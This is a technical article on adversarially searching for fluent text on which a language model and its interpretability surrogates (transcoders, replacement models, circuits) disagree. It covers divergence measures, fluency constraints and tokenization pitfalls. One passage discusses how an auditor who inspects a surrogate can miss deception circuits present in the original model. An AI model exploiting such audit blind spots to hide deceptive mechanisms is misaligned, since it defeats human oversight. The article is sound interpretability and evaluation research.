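# Searching for fluent text on which a language model and its surrogate disagree

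## Surrogates of language models and how their fidelity is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Large models contain billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at them why a model produced a particular answer. Researchers therefore sometimes build a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first but is easier to interpret or needs less computation to run. They study the surrogate and apply what they learn to the original.

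How safe that last step is depends on how well the surrogate imitates the original model. The usual check is to run both models over a large sample of text and measure how closely their outputs agree on average. But two models can agree very well on average and still disagree on a particular ordinary sentence. A disagreement search looks for such sentences. An algorithm proposes text, compares the two models' outputs on it, and keeps the text on which they differ most, provided it still reads like something a person might write. Below, M is the original model and S is the surrogate.

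### Tokens, next-token distributions and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Given a prompt x, the model M computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, and P_M(v | x) is the probability of token v after x.

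The same probabilities give a rough measure of how natural a prompt is. A scoring language model (M itself, or some third model) goes through the prompt and gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it. The cross-entropy of the prompt is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. If the scoring model gives the four tokens of "The soup is hot" the probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the negative logarithms are 1.39, 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the cross-entropy, is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. A uniform choice among four tokens would have the same perplexity. If the last word is instead "Tuesday", with probability 1/1024, the cross-entropy doubles to 2.77 and the perplexity rises to 16.

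Perplexity is a usable but crude proxy for fluency. Repetitive text has very low perplexity, and a correct sentence full of rare names has high perplexity.

### Transcoders and replacement models

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, and the model computes its next-token scores from its final state.

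The MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron in them tends to activate on many unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP that avoids this by being much wider and mostly inactive. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations. For an MLP input h,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(h) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

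where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The encoder matrix determines how strongly a feature activates, and the decoder matrix holds the vector that the feature contributes to the output. Training minimises

$$\lVert MLP(h) - TC(h)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared term penalizes deviation from the true MLP output. The other term penalizes activation, so that only a few features are active on any one token. The weight α controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. M's parameters stay fixed throughout.

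Sparsity makes the features readable. Dunefsky and colleagues examined one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that responded most to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Polish and other European surnames. In a blind rating of 50 random features from a transcoder on a larger model, they found an interpretable pattern in 41. Transcoders can need to be very wide. Those that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used for the Qwen-3 family of open models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features each.

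A replacement model is M with every MLP replaced by a transcoder. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built theirs from cross-layer transcoders, a variant in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Either kind of replacement model embeds the prompt and computes attention as M does, but adds the transcoders' reconstruction of each MLP's output to the residual stream in place of the output itself.

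During training, each transcoder receives inputs recorded from M. In the replacement model, the transcoder at layer 10 receives a residual stream that already contains the errors of layers 1 to 9, and it was not trained on such inputs. Errors can therefore compound with depth, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. A test that replaces only one MLP with its transcoder cannot detect this compounding.

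### Distilled models

A distilled model is another kind of surrogate. Its developers train a student network, usually smaller than M, to match M's output probabilities on a body of text. The student may have fewer layers, narrower vectors or a different architecture. The basic training objective does not require its internal states to resemble M's.

A replacement model keeps M's tokenizer, vocabulary and attention weights, so the two models' next-token distributions cover the same tokens and can be compared entry by entry. A student may have a different tokenizer, in which case a word that is one token for the teacher can be three for the student. Their next-token distributions then cover different tokens, so the models have to be compared on something they share, such as the probability of a whole word or a whole answer. Their perplexities aren't comparable either, because perplexity is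 averaged per token.

Both kinds of surrogate can give wrong outputs on any prompt, including prompts from their own training data. This is not true of the version of the replacement model that researchers use most to explain individual outputs.

### The local replacement model

Someone who wants to explain why M gave a particular output on a particular prompt p has little use for a surrogate that gives a different one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for the prompt under study. The construction, which Hanna and Ameisen also use, goes as follows:

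1. Run M on p. At every layer and token position, record the MLP's input and output, the attention pattern (the weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators that M's normalisation steps use to rescale vectors.
2. Feed the recorded MLP inputs to the transcoders and compute their reconstructions.
3. Subtract each reconstruction from the true MLP output. The difference is the error term, a fixed vector for that layer and position.
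4. Replace each MLP by its transcoder plus the error term.
5. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values, so that they count as constants from then on.

Freezing removes every nonlinearity except those inside the transcoders. The input to each feature, before its activation function, becomes a weighted sum of earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, so a researcher can state exactly how much one feature contributed to another. However, the analysis takes the attention patterns as given and does not explain how they arose.

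The error terms guarantee agreement with M on p. At the first layer the transcoder gets the true input, and its reconstruction plus the error term equals the true MLP output. So the next layer also gets its true input, and the same reasoning applies at each layer up to the final scores. The guarantee holds however bad the transcoders are, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoders miss. Ameisen and colleagues show an extreme case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals. On the garbled part of the prompt, nearly everything in the resulting graph of the computation is error terms, so the explanation cannot be traced back through that part, but the local replacement model reproduces M's refusal exactly.

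A disagreement search that rebuilds the local replacement model for each candidate prompt will measure zero divergence on every candidate, because the error terms make that model's outputs match the original model's by construction. The result gives no information about the transcoders. The natural target for the search is the replacement model without error terms, whose outputs can differ from the original model's on any prompt.

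One could also build the local replacement model on p and run it on a new prompt q, keeping p's error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. A search over q would measure how quickly the accuracy falls. This measurement would be messier, however. The error terms belong to particular positions in p, and the frozen attention patterns are weights between p's tokens, so q needs the same number of tokens unless the experimenter unfreezes the attention patterns. A large divergence on q might also come entirely from outdated attention patterns or error terms, even if the transcoders reconstruct q's MLP outputs quite well.

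### Measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is top-1 agreement, the share of prompts on which M and S give the highest probability to the same token. Ameisen and colleagues report it for their replacement models, the best of which reached about 50% on a small 18-layer transformer.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) uses the whole distribution. For a prompt x it is

$$D(x) = \sum_v P_M(v\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_M(v\mid x)}{P_S(v\mid x)}$$

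The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit as S's probability approaches zero for a token that is likely under M. It is not symmetric, so swapping M and S generally changes the value.

These two measures can rank prompts differently. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and M gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 while S gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The top tokens differ, so this counts as a failure of top-1 agreement, though the divergence is under 0.001. If M instead gives 0.99 and 0.01 while S gives 0.51 and 0.49, the top tokens match, but the divergence is 0.62. A search that only looked for differences in the top token would return many prompts where the top two tokens are nearly tied.

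Dunefsky and colleagues use a third measure, the change in loss. They compute M's average cross-entropy on the actual next tokens of a large dataset, then swap in a transcoder and compute the average again. Unlike KL divergence, this measure can miss disagreements between S and M. If S gives the actual next token half M's probability on one prompt and double M's probability on another, the two changes cancel and the average loss stays the same.

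Loss recovery, a related measure, places the surrogate's loss on a scale from the loss with the component knocked out (0%) to M's own loss (100%). If the loss is 3.0 for M, 8.0 for the knocked-out model and 3.5 for the surrogate, recovery is 90%. If a harsher knockout raises the knocked-out model's loss to 13.0, the same surrogate scores 95%.

All of these measures are averaged into a single number, which can hide a large failure. Four invented prompts illustrate this. For simplicity, all probability not given to the listed token goes to one alternative token.

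| Prompt | M's top token | Probability under M | Probability under S | D(x) | Occurrences per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 333 |
| She poured the tea into the | cup | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 333 |
| Two plus three equals | five | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.011 | 333 |
| The tunnel is closed but the bridge is | open | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.74 | 1 |

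On the last prompt, a plain English sentence, S puts almost all its probability on the bridge being closed. Its scores over the thousand prompts still look excellent, with 99.9% top-1 agreement and a mean divergence of 0.010. A different surrogate with a divergence of 0.010 on every prompt would have the same mean but be much safer to reason from. A test set of a few hundred prompts would most likely miss the bridge sentence.

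In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of what networks compute internally), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about the published evidence on cross-layer transcoders. The tests used short sequences from the transcoders' training data, with top-1 agreement as the main result. Barez, Wu and colleagues judge that the transcoders have not been adequately tested on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, and they warn that KL divergence might show a different pattern than top-1 agreement does.

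### The proxy fidelity problem

Even a surrogate that matched M's outputs on every prompt might not explain M well. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so a surrogate may contain features and circuits that M lacks, or lack some that M has. In their example, an auditor searches a surrogate for circuits that implement deception and finds none. The auditor can conclude only that the surrogate has no such circuit, because M may still have one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same point about transcoders. They note that agreement in outputs is a behavioural test, so it cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike.

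Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case small enough to check by hand. The layer to imitate computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers exactly this solution. Olah then repeated one fixed vector, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, in the training data. When the vector made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature for it alone, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The original layer has no such feature and processes the vector like any other input. Adding a training term that matches the transcoder's derivatives to the layer's removed the memorised feature. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and we cannot infer from a one-layer toy how often transcoders on real models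 do this.

Cross-layer transcoders may have a further incentive of this sort, since their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model of Boolean logic, they can replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations and still match the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar result in a language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features at layer 1. If M does work through the chain, the cross-layer transcoder's account is easier to read but misrepresents how M computes its answer.

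Researchers usually test whether a surrogate captures a model's mechanism by intervening on the model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin, and the surrogate's features suggest that Texas is an intermediate step. When researchers suppressed the Texas feature and added one for California, the original model answered Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld grant that this check is partly independent of the surrogate, because the effect appears in the original model's output, though the manipulated features still come from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of such interventions in the original model and the local replacement model, and found that they were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

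A disagreement search only compares outputs, so it does none of this, but it can still reveal some differences in mechanism. If the replacement model and M give different distributions on a prompt, then the transcoders' computation differs from that of M's MLPs on that prompt, and explanations drawn from the replacement model there are suspect. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data could have learned a different function, with large errors on unfamiliar inputs. A search might find those errors, but it cannot detect a surrogate that matches M's outputs on all text through a different computation.

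## The search problem stated formally

A disagreement search looks for a prompt x that has a high divergence D(x) and also reads naturally, two aims that conflict. With cross-entropy H(x) as a proxy for fluency, both aims can be expressed numerically and combined in several ways.

### A limit or a penalty

The constrained form places a limit τ on cross-entropy and looks for the largest divergence among the prompts that respect it:

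$$\max_x\; D(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(x)\le\tau$$

The penalised form has no limit. It subtracts the cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight λ ≥ 0:

$$\max_x\; D(x)-\lambda H(x)$$

The subtracted term is the fluency penalty, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0.5, the search accepts an increase of 1 in cross-entropy if divergence rises by more than 0.5.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used the penalised form in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* to find text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model. They had no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance, so their algorithm uses several values at once. A limit on cross-entropy is easier to choose because we can measure the cross-entropy of ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues found an average of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1 for 12-token slices of the Pile, a large text collection, and treated anything below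 6 as within the normal range.

Every solution of the penalised problem also solves a constrained one. Suppose x* maximises D(x) − λH(x), and let x be any prompt that is at least as fluent as x*. Because no prompt scores higher than x*,

$$D(x)\le D(x^*)+\lambda\,\bigl(H(x)-H(x^*)\bigr)\le D(x^*)$$

So x* has the largest divergence of all prompts with cross-entropy at most H(x*), which means it solves the constrained problem with τ = H(x*). Everett showed this in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, for any real-valued objective over any set. The result therefore applies to the set of all prompts, even though it has no smooth structure.

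The converse is false, and three invented prompts are enough to show it.

| Prompt | H(x) | D(x) | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.88 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 0.2 | −1.55 | −2.88 | −5.05 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 | −1.50 | −3.40 | −6.50 |
| C | 6.0 | 2.4 | −0.60 | −2.88 | −6.60 |

With τ = 5.2, prompt C violates the constraint and B has a higher divergence than A, so B solves the constrained problem. B solves the penalised problem only if it scores at least as well as A, which requires λ ≤ 0.53, and at least as well as C, which requires λ ≥ 1.4. No λ satisfies both conditions. The solution to the penalised problem is C when λ is below 0.88 and A when it is above.

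Plotting divergence on the vertical axis against cross-entropy on the horizontal shows why. At B's cross-entropy, the straight line from A to C passes through a divergence of 1.52, well above B. Maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to lowering a straight line of slope λ until it touches a point, and that line always touches A or C before B. Yet all three prompts lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which no other prompt is both more fluent and more divergent. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the term "unsupported" for points like B, which no weighted sum of the objectives selects. The constrained form can select B. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, restates the general theorem that every point on the frontier solves the constrained problem for some setting of the limits.

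How much this matters for real prompts depends on the shape of the frontier. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, noted that in many practical problems no weight hits the desired limit exactly, but the penalised form still gives good approximate answers if there are enough points near the outer boundary. Language offers an enormous number of prompts, but the frontier's shape determines whether they help. If divergence rises quickly at first and then levels off as the text gets less fluent, a penalised search can reach nearly the whole frontier. If divergence rises slowly at first and then steeply, as from A to C, the middle of the frontier lies below the straight line between them, and extra prompts there don't help.

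The experimenter can also get around the problem simply by recording the cross-entropy and divergence of every candidate the search evaluates, then picking the most divergent one under the cross-entropy limit. The argument about B concerns the exact maximiser, but a real search evaluates thousands of candidates on the way to its answer. If a penalised search evaluates B, this method will select it.

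Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, met this problem with fixed weights when generating text by gradient descent. In their machine translation example, every fixed weighting they tried improved only one of the two objectives. They switched to thresholds and let the weights change during the search, with each weight growing as long as the text violates its threshold. Their method maximises the probability of the text and sets thresholds on its other properties. The equivalent here would be to look for the most fluent prompt with a divergence of at least 1.0, which would again be B. Kumar and colleagues also found that the search could quickly meet its thresholds with disfluent text, so they started with thresholds loose enough that only fluency counted, then tightened them gradually.

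A fixed penalty is also weak in a disagreement search because KL divergence has no upper bound, so a large enough divergence can outweigh the penalty. At λ = 1, prompt A scores −3.3, while a string of random tokens with a cross-entropy of 11 and a divergence of 8 scores higher, at −3. Any limit on cross-entropy near the range of ordinary text would exclude the random string.

### Searching for a distribution of prompts

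Both forms above return a single prompt. An experimenter who wants a varied collection of failures can instead look for a distribution q over prompts, from which to draw as many as needed. Let p be the distribution of text under some language model. The sampling form rewards a high average divergence and penalises departure from p:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[D(x)]-\lambda\,KL(q\,\|\,p)$$

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

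$$\sum_x q(x)\left[D(x)-\lambda\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]=-\lambda\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{D(x)/\lambda}}$$

Now define

$$q^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{D(x)/\lambda},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,e^{D(x)/\lambda}$$

The objective then equals λ ln Z − λ KL(q‖q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when q = q*. So the best distribution is q*, the language model's own distribution reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula for language models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward in place of D. In Bayesian terms, p is a prior over text and q* is the posterior. A very large λ makes q* almost equal to p, and a λ close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the most divergent string, however unnatural.

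The most probable prompt under q* maximises ln p(x) + D(x)/λ. For a prompt of n tokens, ln p(x) = −nH(x), so multiplying through by λ turns this into

$$\max_x\; D(x)-\lambda n H(x)$$

This is the penalised problem with weight λn. If all prompts have the same length, the two problems are the same after rescaling λ. If lengths vary, the sampling form favours shorter prompts because it penalises the total surprise of the text, while the penalised form uses the average.

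So B is never the most probable prompt under q* either. But a sampler also returns less probable prompts, and how often it returns a given kind depends on the number of prompts of that kind as well as their scores. Suppose A, B and C each have 12 tokens and λn is 0.88. A and C are then equally probable, and B is about 1,200 times less probable than either. If the language contains 10,000 prompts with B's two values for every one with A's or C's, the sampler will return a B-like prompt about eight times as often as an A-like one.

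The KL term does a second job. It equals the average total surprise of q's prompts under p, minus the entropy of q, which measures how widely q spreads its probability:

$$KL(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\ln p(x)]-\mathrm{Entropy}(q)$$

An objective that kept only the average surprise would not reward variety. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that if only the averages of two per-output scores count, a generator with at most two different outputs can reach every optimal trade-off. In the example, if the average cross-entropy must not exceed 5.2, the best generator returns C 68% of the time and A otherwise, for a mean divergence of 1.70. It never produces B, and it usually returns C even though C's own cross-entropy is above the limit. A limit on fluency therefore has to apply to each prompt separately.

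### What a good average leaves open

Suppose S has passed the usual test, and its mean divergence from M on text drawn from p is ε. Divergence is never negative, so the prompts with a divergence of at least t contribute at least t times their total probability to the mean. This gives Markov's inequality:

$$P(D\ge t)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{t}$$

If ε = 0.01 and t is C's divergence of 2.4, the divergence could be that large on up to 0.42% of prompts. Someone who runs a million prompts through the surrogate could encounter more than 4,000 such prompts. The same kind of bound easily allows the bridge sentence from the previous section.

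For one particular string the same reasoning gives

$$D(x)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p(x)}$$

This bound is almost always useless. A 12-token prompt with a perplexity of 100 has probability 100⁻¹², or 10⁻²⁴, so the bound on its divergence is 10²². To guarantee a divergence of at most 1, the prompt would need a probability of at least 0.01, which requires a perplexity below 1.5, and hardly any text is that predictable.

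There could also be many such failures. The mean could stay within ε even if 10²¹ different prompts of this kind each had a divergence of 10. Their total probability would be one in a thousand, so they would contribute 0.01 to the mean, which is all of ε. A test set of ordinary size would contain very few of them or none, while a search that moves towards high divergence might find one quickly.

These bounds show only that fluent failures are possible. Whether a given surrogate has any must be tested empirically. The bounds also apply only to the distribution from which the test text was drawn, so a good average on encyclopedia articles gives no bound for chat messages.

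### Choosing the divergence and the fluency score

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the experimenter has to choose a direction. Suppose M gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, while S gives them 0.999 and 0.001. KL(M‖S) is then 2.76 and KL(S‖M) is 0.69. KL(M‖S) is large when S gives almost no probability to a continuation that M is fairly likely to produce, and KL(S‖M) is large when M gives almost no probability to a continuation that S gives a high probability. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in the evaluation of text generators, where the first direction heavily penalises a model for failing to cover part of the data.

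For a surrogate meant to reveal M's behaviour, KL(M‖S) seems the natural default, because an auditor's worst case is a behaviour of M that the surrogate lacks. A search that uses only this direction will undervalue prompts on which S shows a behaviour that M lacks, which can also mislead an auditor. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a compromise. It averages the KL divergences of M and S from the midpoint of their distributions, so it is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. This bound keeps an extreme divergence from overwhelming the fluency penalty, but it also compresses the differences among the worst failures.

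The next choice is which model computes H(x). Using M requires no extra run, because the run that produces its next-token distribution also gives the probabilities of all the earlier tokens. The same is true of S, but S is a poor choice because its mistakes affect the fluency score. If a longer prompt contains the full bridge sentence, "The tunnel is closed but the bridge is open", S gives the last word a probability of only 0.02. That word then adds 3.9 to the surprise under S and almost nothing under M. Averaged over the nine words, taken as one token each, this alone raises S's cross-entropy by 0.43. A search that scores fluency with S would therefore steer away from text containing the error it should find.

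M has blind spots as well. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture of language models. They proved that if such a model meets a compactness condition and predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity under the model but that it predicts incorrectly. The theorem guarantees that this sequence exists, but not that anyone would write it. Still, it is a reason not to take M's confidence as proof that a prompt is sound.

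Scoring fluency with a third model takes an additional run per candidate but keeps the score independent of the two models being compared. Thompson and colleagues note that their method allows a separate scorer as long as it has the same tokenizer, and that larger scorers led to prompts that people found easier to understand.

The experimenter also has to decide how to combine the surprise of the individual tokens. An average can be low even if one token is absurd. If eleven tokens have a surprise of 2 and the twelfth has a surprise of 20, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion, the cross-entropy is 3.5, and the text counts as being as fluent as prompt A. A limit on the most surprising token prevents this, but it also excludes genuine sentences that contain a rare name. Limiting the average and setting a generous ceiling for single tokens seems more sensible than using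 either limit alone.

A text's average cross-entropy also depends on its length. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored sentences from good Wikipedia articles with GPT-2 large. Most of those under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and perplexity fell as the text got longer. For example, "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" has a perplexity of 187.9 on its own. That is a cross-entropy of 5.24, just over the limit of 5.2. When the sentence before it is included, the perplexity is 60.6, a cross-entropy of 4.10, which is well under the limit. A limit is therefore only meaningful for a particular scorer and prompt length.

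### Where perplexity fails as a measure of naturalness

A search tests a fluency score much more severely than ordinary evaluation does, because an effective search will tend to find any unnatural text that scores well.

Repetition is the best-documented case. Wang and colleagues repeated the last tokens of each of their Wikipedia sentences. One extra copy of the final token lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 235, and nine copies lowered it to 36. Twelve copies of the last ten tokens lowered it below 5. A few extreme sentences inflate the starting average, but with nine copies of the final token, perplexity rose for only about one sentence in 200.

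The obvious remedy is to bound cross-entropy from below as well as above. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for searches of this kind, reports only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and on a subset of examples the scores agreed closely with human ratings of fluency. However, the lower bound would exclude about a quarter of genuine 12-token slices if the figures of Thompson and colleagues for the Pile carry over and are roughly normally distributed. The search would then miss stock phrases and other highly predictable text, where a surrogate may also fail.

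Another common suggestion, adding a second scorer, helps against text that exploits a quirk of one model, because the other model is unlikely to share the quirk, but it does not help against repetition. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured the perplexity of generated text with a stronger model than the one under study, and the results did not match the text's coherence. The paper suggests that this is because, after 20 copies of a token, any language model will predict that the next 20 are the same.

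Text evaluators therefore often add a count-based check, the unigram entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies within a text. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) credits it with avoiding extreme repetition. In a prompt of 12 tokens, it ranges from zero, if all tokens are the same, to 2.48, if all are different. But a random list of 12 different words also gets 2.48, so the check detects only repetition. Averaging over texts makes it weaker. *Open CDLM* (2026) mixed repetitive, low-entropy texts with randomly stitched, high-entropy ones. Across all 512 texts, perplexity fell by 25.3%, an apparent improvement, while mean unigram entropy fell by only 0.11%. A disagreement search should therefore check the perplexity and unigram entropy of each prompt, not the averages of a batch.

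Nonsense without any repetition can also pass. In one task from Graham and colleagues, the search had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that "rash" became a more likely description of the plan. It produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes the medical sense of "rash" more likely. An upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy allows a lot of such text. Thompson and colleagues print a prompt that is a jumble of words and code symbols, with a perplexity of 6,718, or a cross-entropy of 8.8. It would pass a limit of 9 but not their own limit of 6.

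A tighter limit is still not a test of grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) examined 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* When two sentences had almost the same meaning, the difference in their probabilities correlated with human judgements. Across unrelated sentences, probability was poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because it also depends on how likely people are to express that meaning. This suggests that a search that starts from a real sentence and edits it should compare each candidate with the original. The comparison is reliable only while the edits barely change the meaning, and a long search will usually change it much more.

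A strict perplexity limit can also reject good text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared several generated continuations under the open model OLMo2-13B. A string of repetitions and a very simple sentence had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence in which the word "carrot" describes a sound had the highest. A surrogate trained on common text might fail on unusual but correct sentences like this one, and a strict limit removes them from the search.

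When Wang and colleagues removed the last punctuation mark from each sentence, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. A full stop at the end of a sentence is usually easy to predict, so removing it takes a low per-token loss out of the sentence's average. Prompts in a disagreement search often break off mid-sentence because the search compares the models' predictions of the next word. A perplexity limit based on complete sentences would therefore be too strict for them. Random slices of text, like those that Thompson and colleagues measured, are a better reference.

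### Token sequences that no text produces

All of the scores so far apply to token sequences, and many searches also edit tokens directly. A tokenizer's encoder turns text into tokens, and its decoder turns tokens back into text. Encoding a text and decoding the result always returns the original text, but a token sequence that a search has edited may change when it is decoded and encoded again. No fluency score reliably detects this problem.

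A token sequence is canonical if the encoder produces it for some text, and noncanonical otherwise. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of noncanonical sequences from GPT-2. The tokens "t" and "he" decode to "the", which the encoder turns into a single token. The tokens "Th" and "ing" decode to "Thing", which the encoder splits into "T" and "hing". Each text has one canonical encoding, but the number of noncanonical encodings grows exponentially with the text's length.

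A noncanonical prompt looks normal on a screen, but training data never contains such token sequences. Neither M nor the transcoders of a replacement model have learned to handle them, so a large divergence on them is unsurprising. It is also irrelevant to ordinary use, because anyone who types the same text gets the canonical tokens, on which the two models may agree.

The fluency penalty gives only partial protection against noncanonical token sequences. For the text "Hello, world", Vieira and colleagues found that the canonical encoding was the most probable of hundreds, so a penalty would favour it. But language models give every noncanonical sequence some probability, and a search may still select one if its divergence is large enough to outweigh the extra cross-entropy.

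The remedy is a round-trip check, which decodes the candidate, encodes the text again and compares the tokens. If they differ, the search can discard the candidate or continue with the canonical version. If it continues, it must recompute D and H, and the length may have changed. For example, the two tokens "Th" and "inging" become three, "T", "hing" and "ing". Vieira and colleagues prove that for byte-pair encoding, the most widely used kind of tokenizer, the check is also valid for unfinished sequences, so a search that builds its prompt from left to right can apply it after every token. In the sampling form, setting p(x) to zero for every noncanonical x and rescaling the rest is enough. Since q* is proportional to p, those sequences then have probability zero under q* too, however large their divergence.

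## Disagreement found by scanning existing text

The simplest disagreement search involves no optimisation. The experimenter runs M and S over a large collection of text, computes the divergence for every prompt and reads the prompts where it is largest. People wrote the text, so the search needs no fluency penalty, and the tokens come straight from the tokenizer, so they are all canonical. Scanning also takes little compute per prompt, because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in a single run. An article of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 prompts, one ending at each token.

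A scan is limited to prompts that are already in the collection. A method that constructs its own prompts is worth the effort only if it finds larger divergences than a scan does on equally natural text, using the same amount of computation.

### Circuits tested on their worst inputs

The surrogates that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* were circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's own components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular task. If they are right, the model should behave the same on that task when everything outside the circuit is disabled. The three circuits came from earlier publications:

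- Indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the answer is Tiffany.
- Greater-than, also in GPT-2 small. The prompt "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" requires a two-digit number above 94.
- Docstring, in a four-layer transformer that has attention but no MLPs. The prompt is a Python function whose written description covers only some of its parameters, and the model has to name the next one.

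Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso disabled the rest of the model with resample ablation. They ran the model on a second prompt x̃ from the same task, called the corrupted prompt, and recorded what each component contributed. Then they ran it on the real prompt x. For each connection from a component X to a component Y outside the circuit, they replaced X's contribution to Y's input with the one recorded on x̃. This is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier contributions. A component can therefore pass its output from the real run to some components and its output from the corrupted run to others. The divergence is KL(M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)), where C is the output of the model with these substitutions.

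For each task they drew 1,000 real and 1,000 corrupted prompts from the task's templates and computed the divergence for all million pairs. They also ran a less demanding test on pairs whose prompts were as similar to each other as in the datasets originally used to find the circuits. In IOI, for example, the two prompts had the same object and place and differed only in the names.

| Task | Pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
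|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The average divergence is large for mixed pairs and much smaller for matched pairs. Even with matched pairs, though, the worst case for the IOI circuit is 15 times the mean and more than 15 standard deviations above it.

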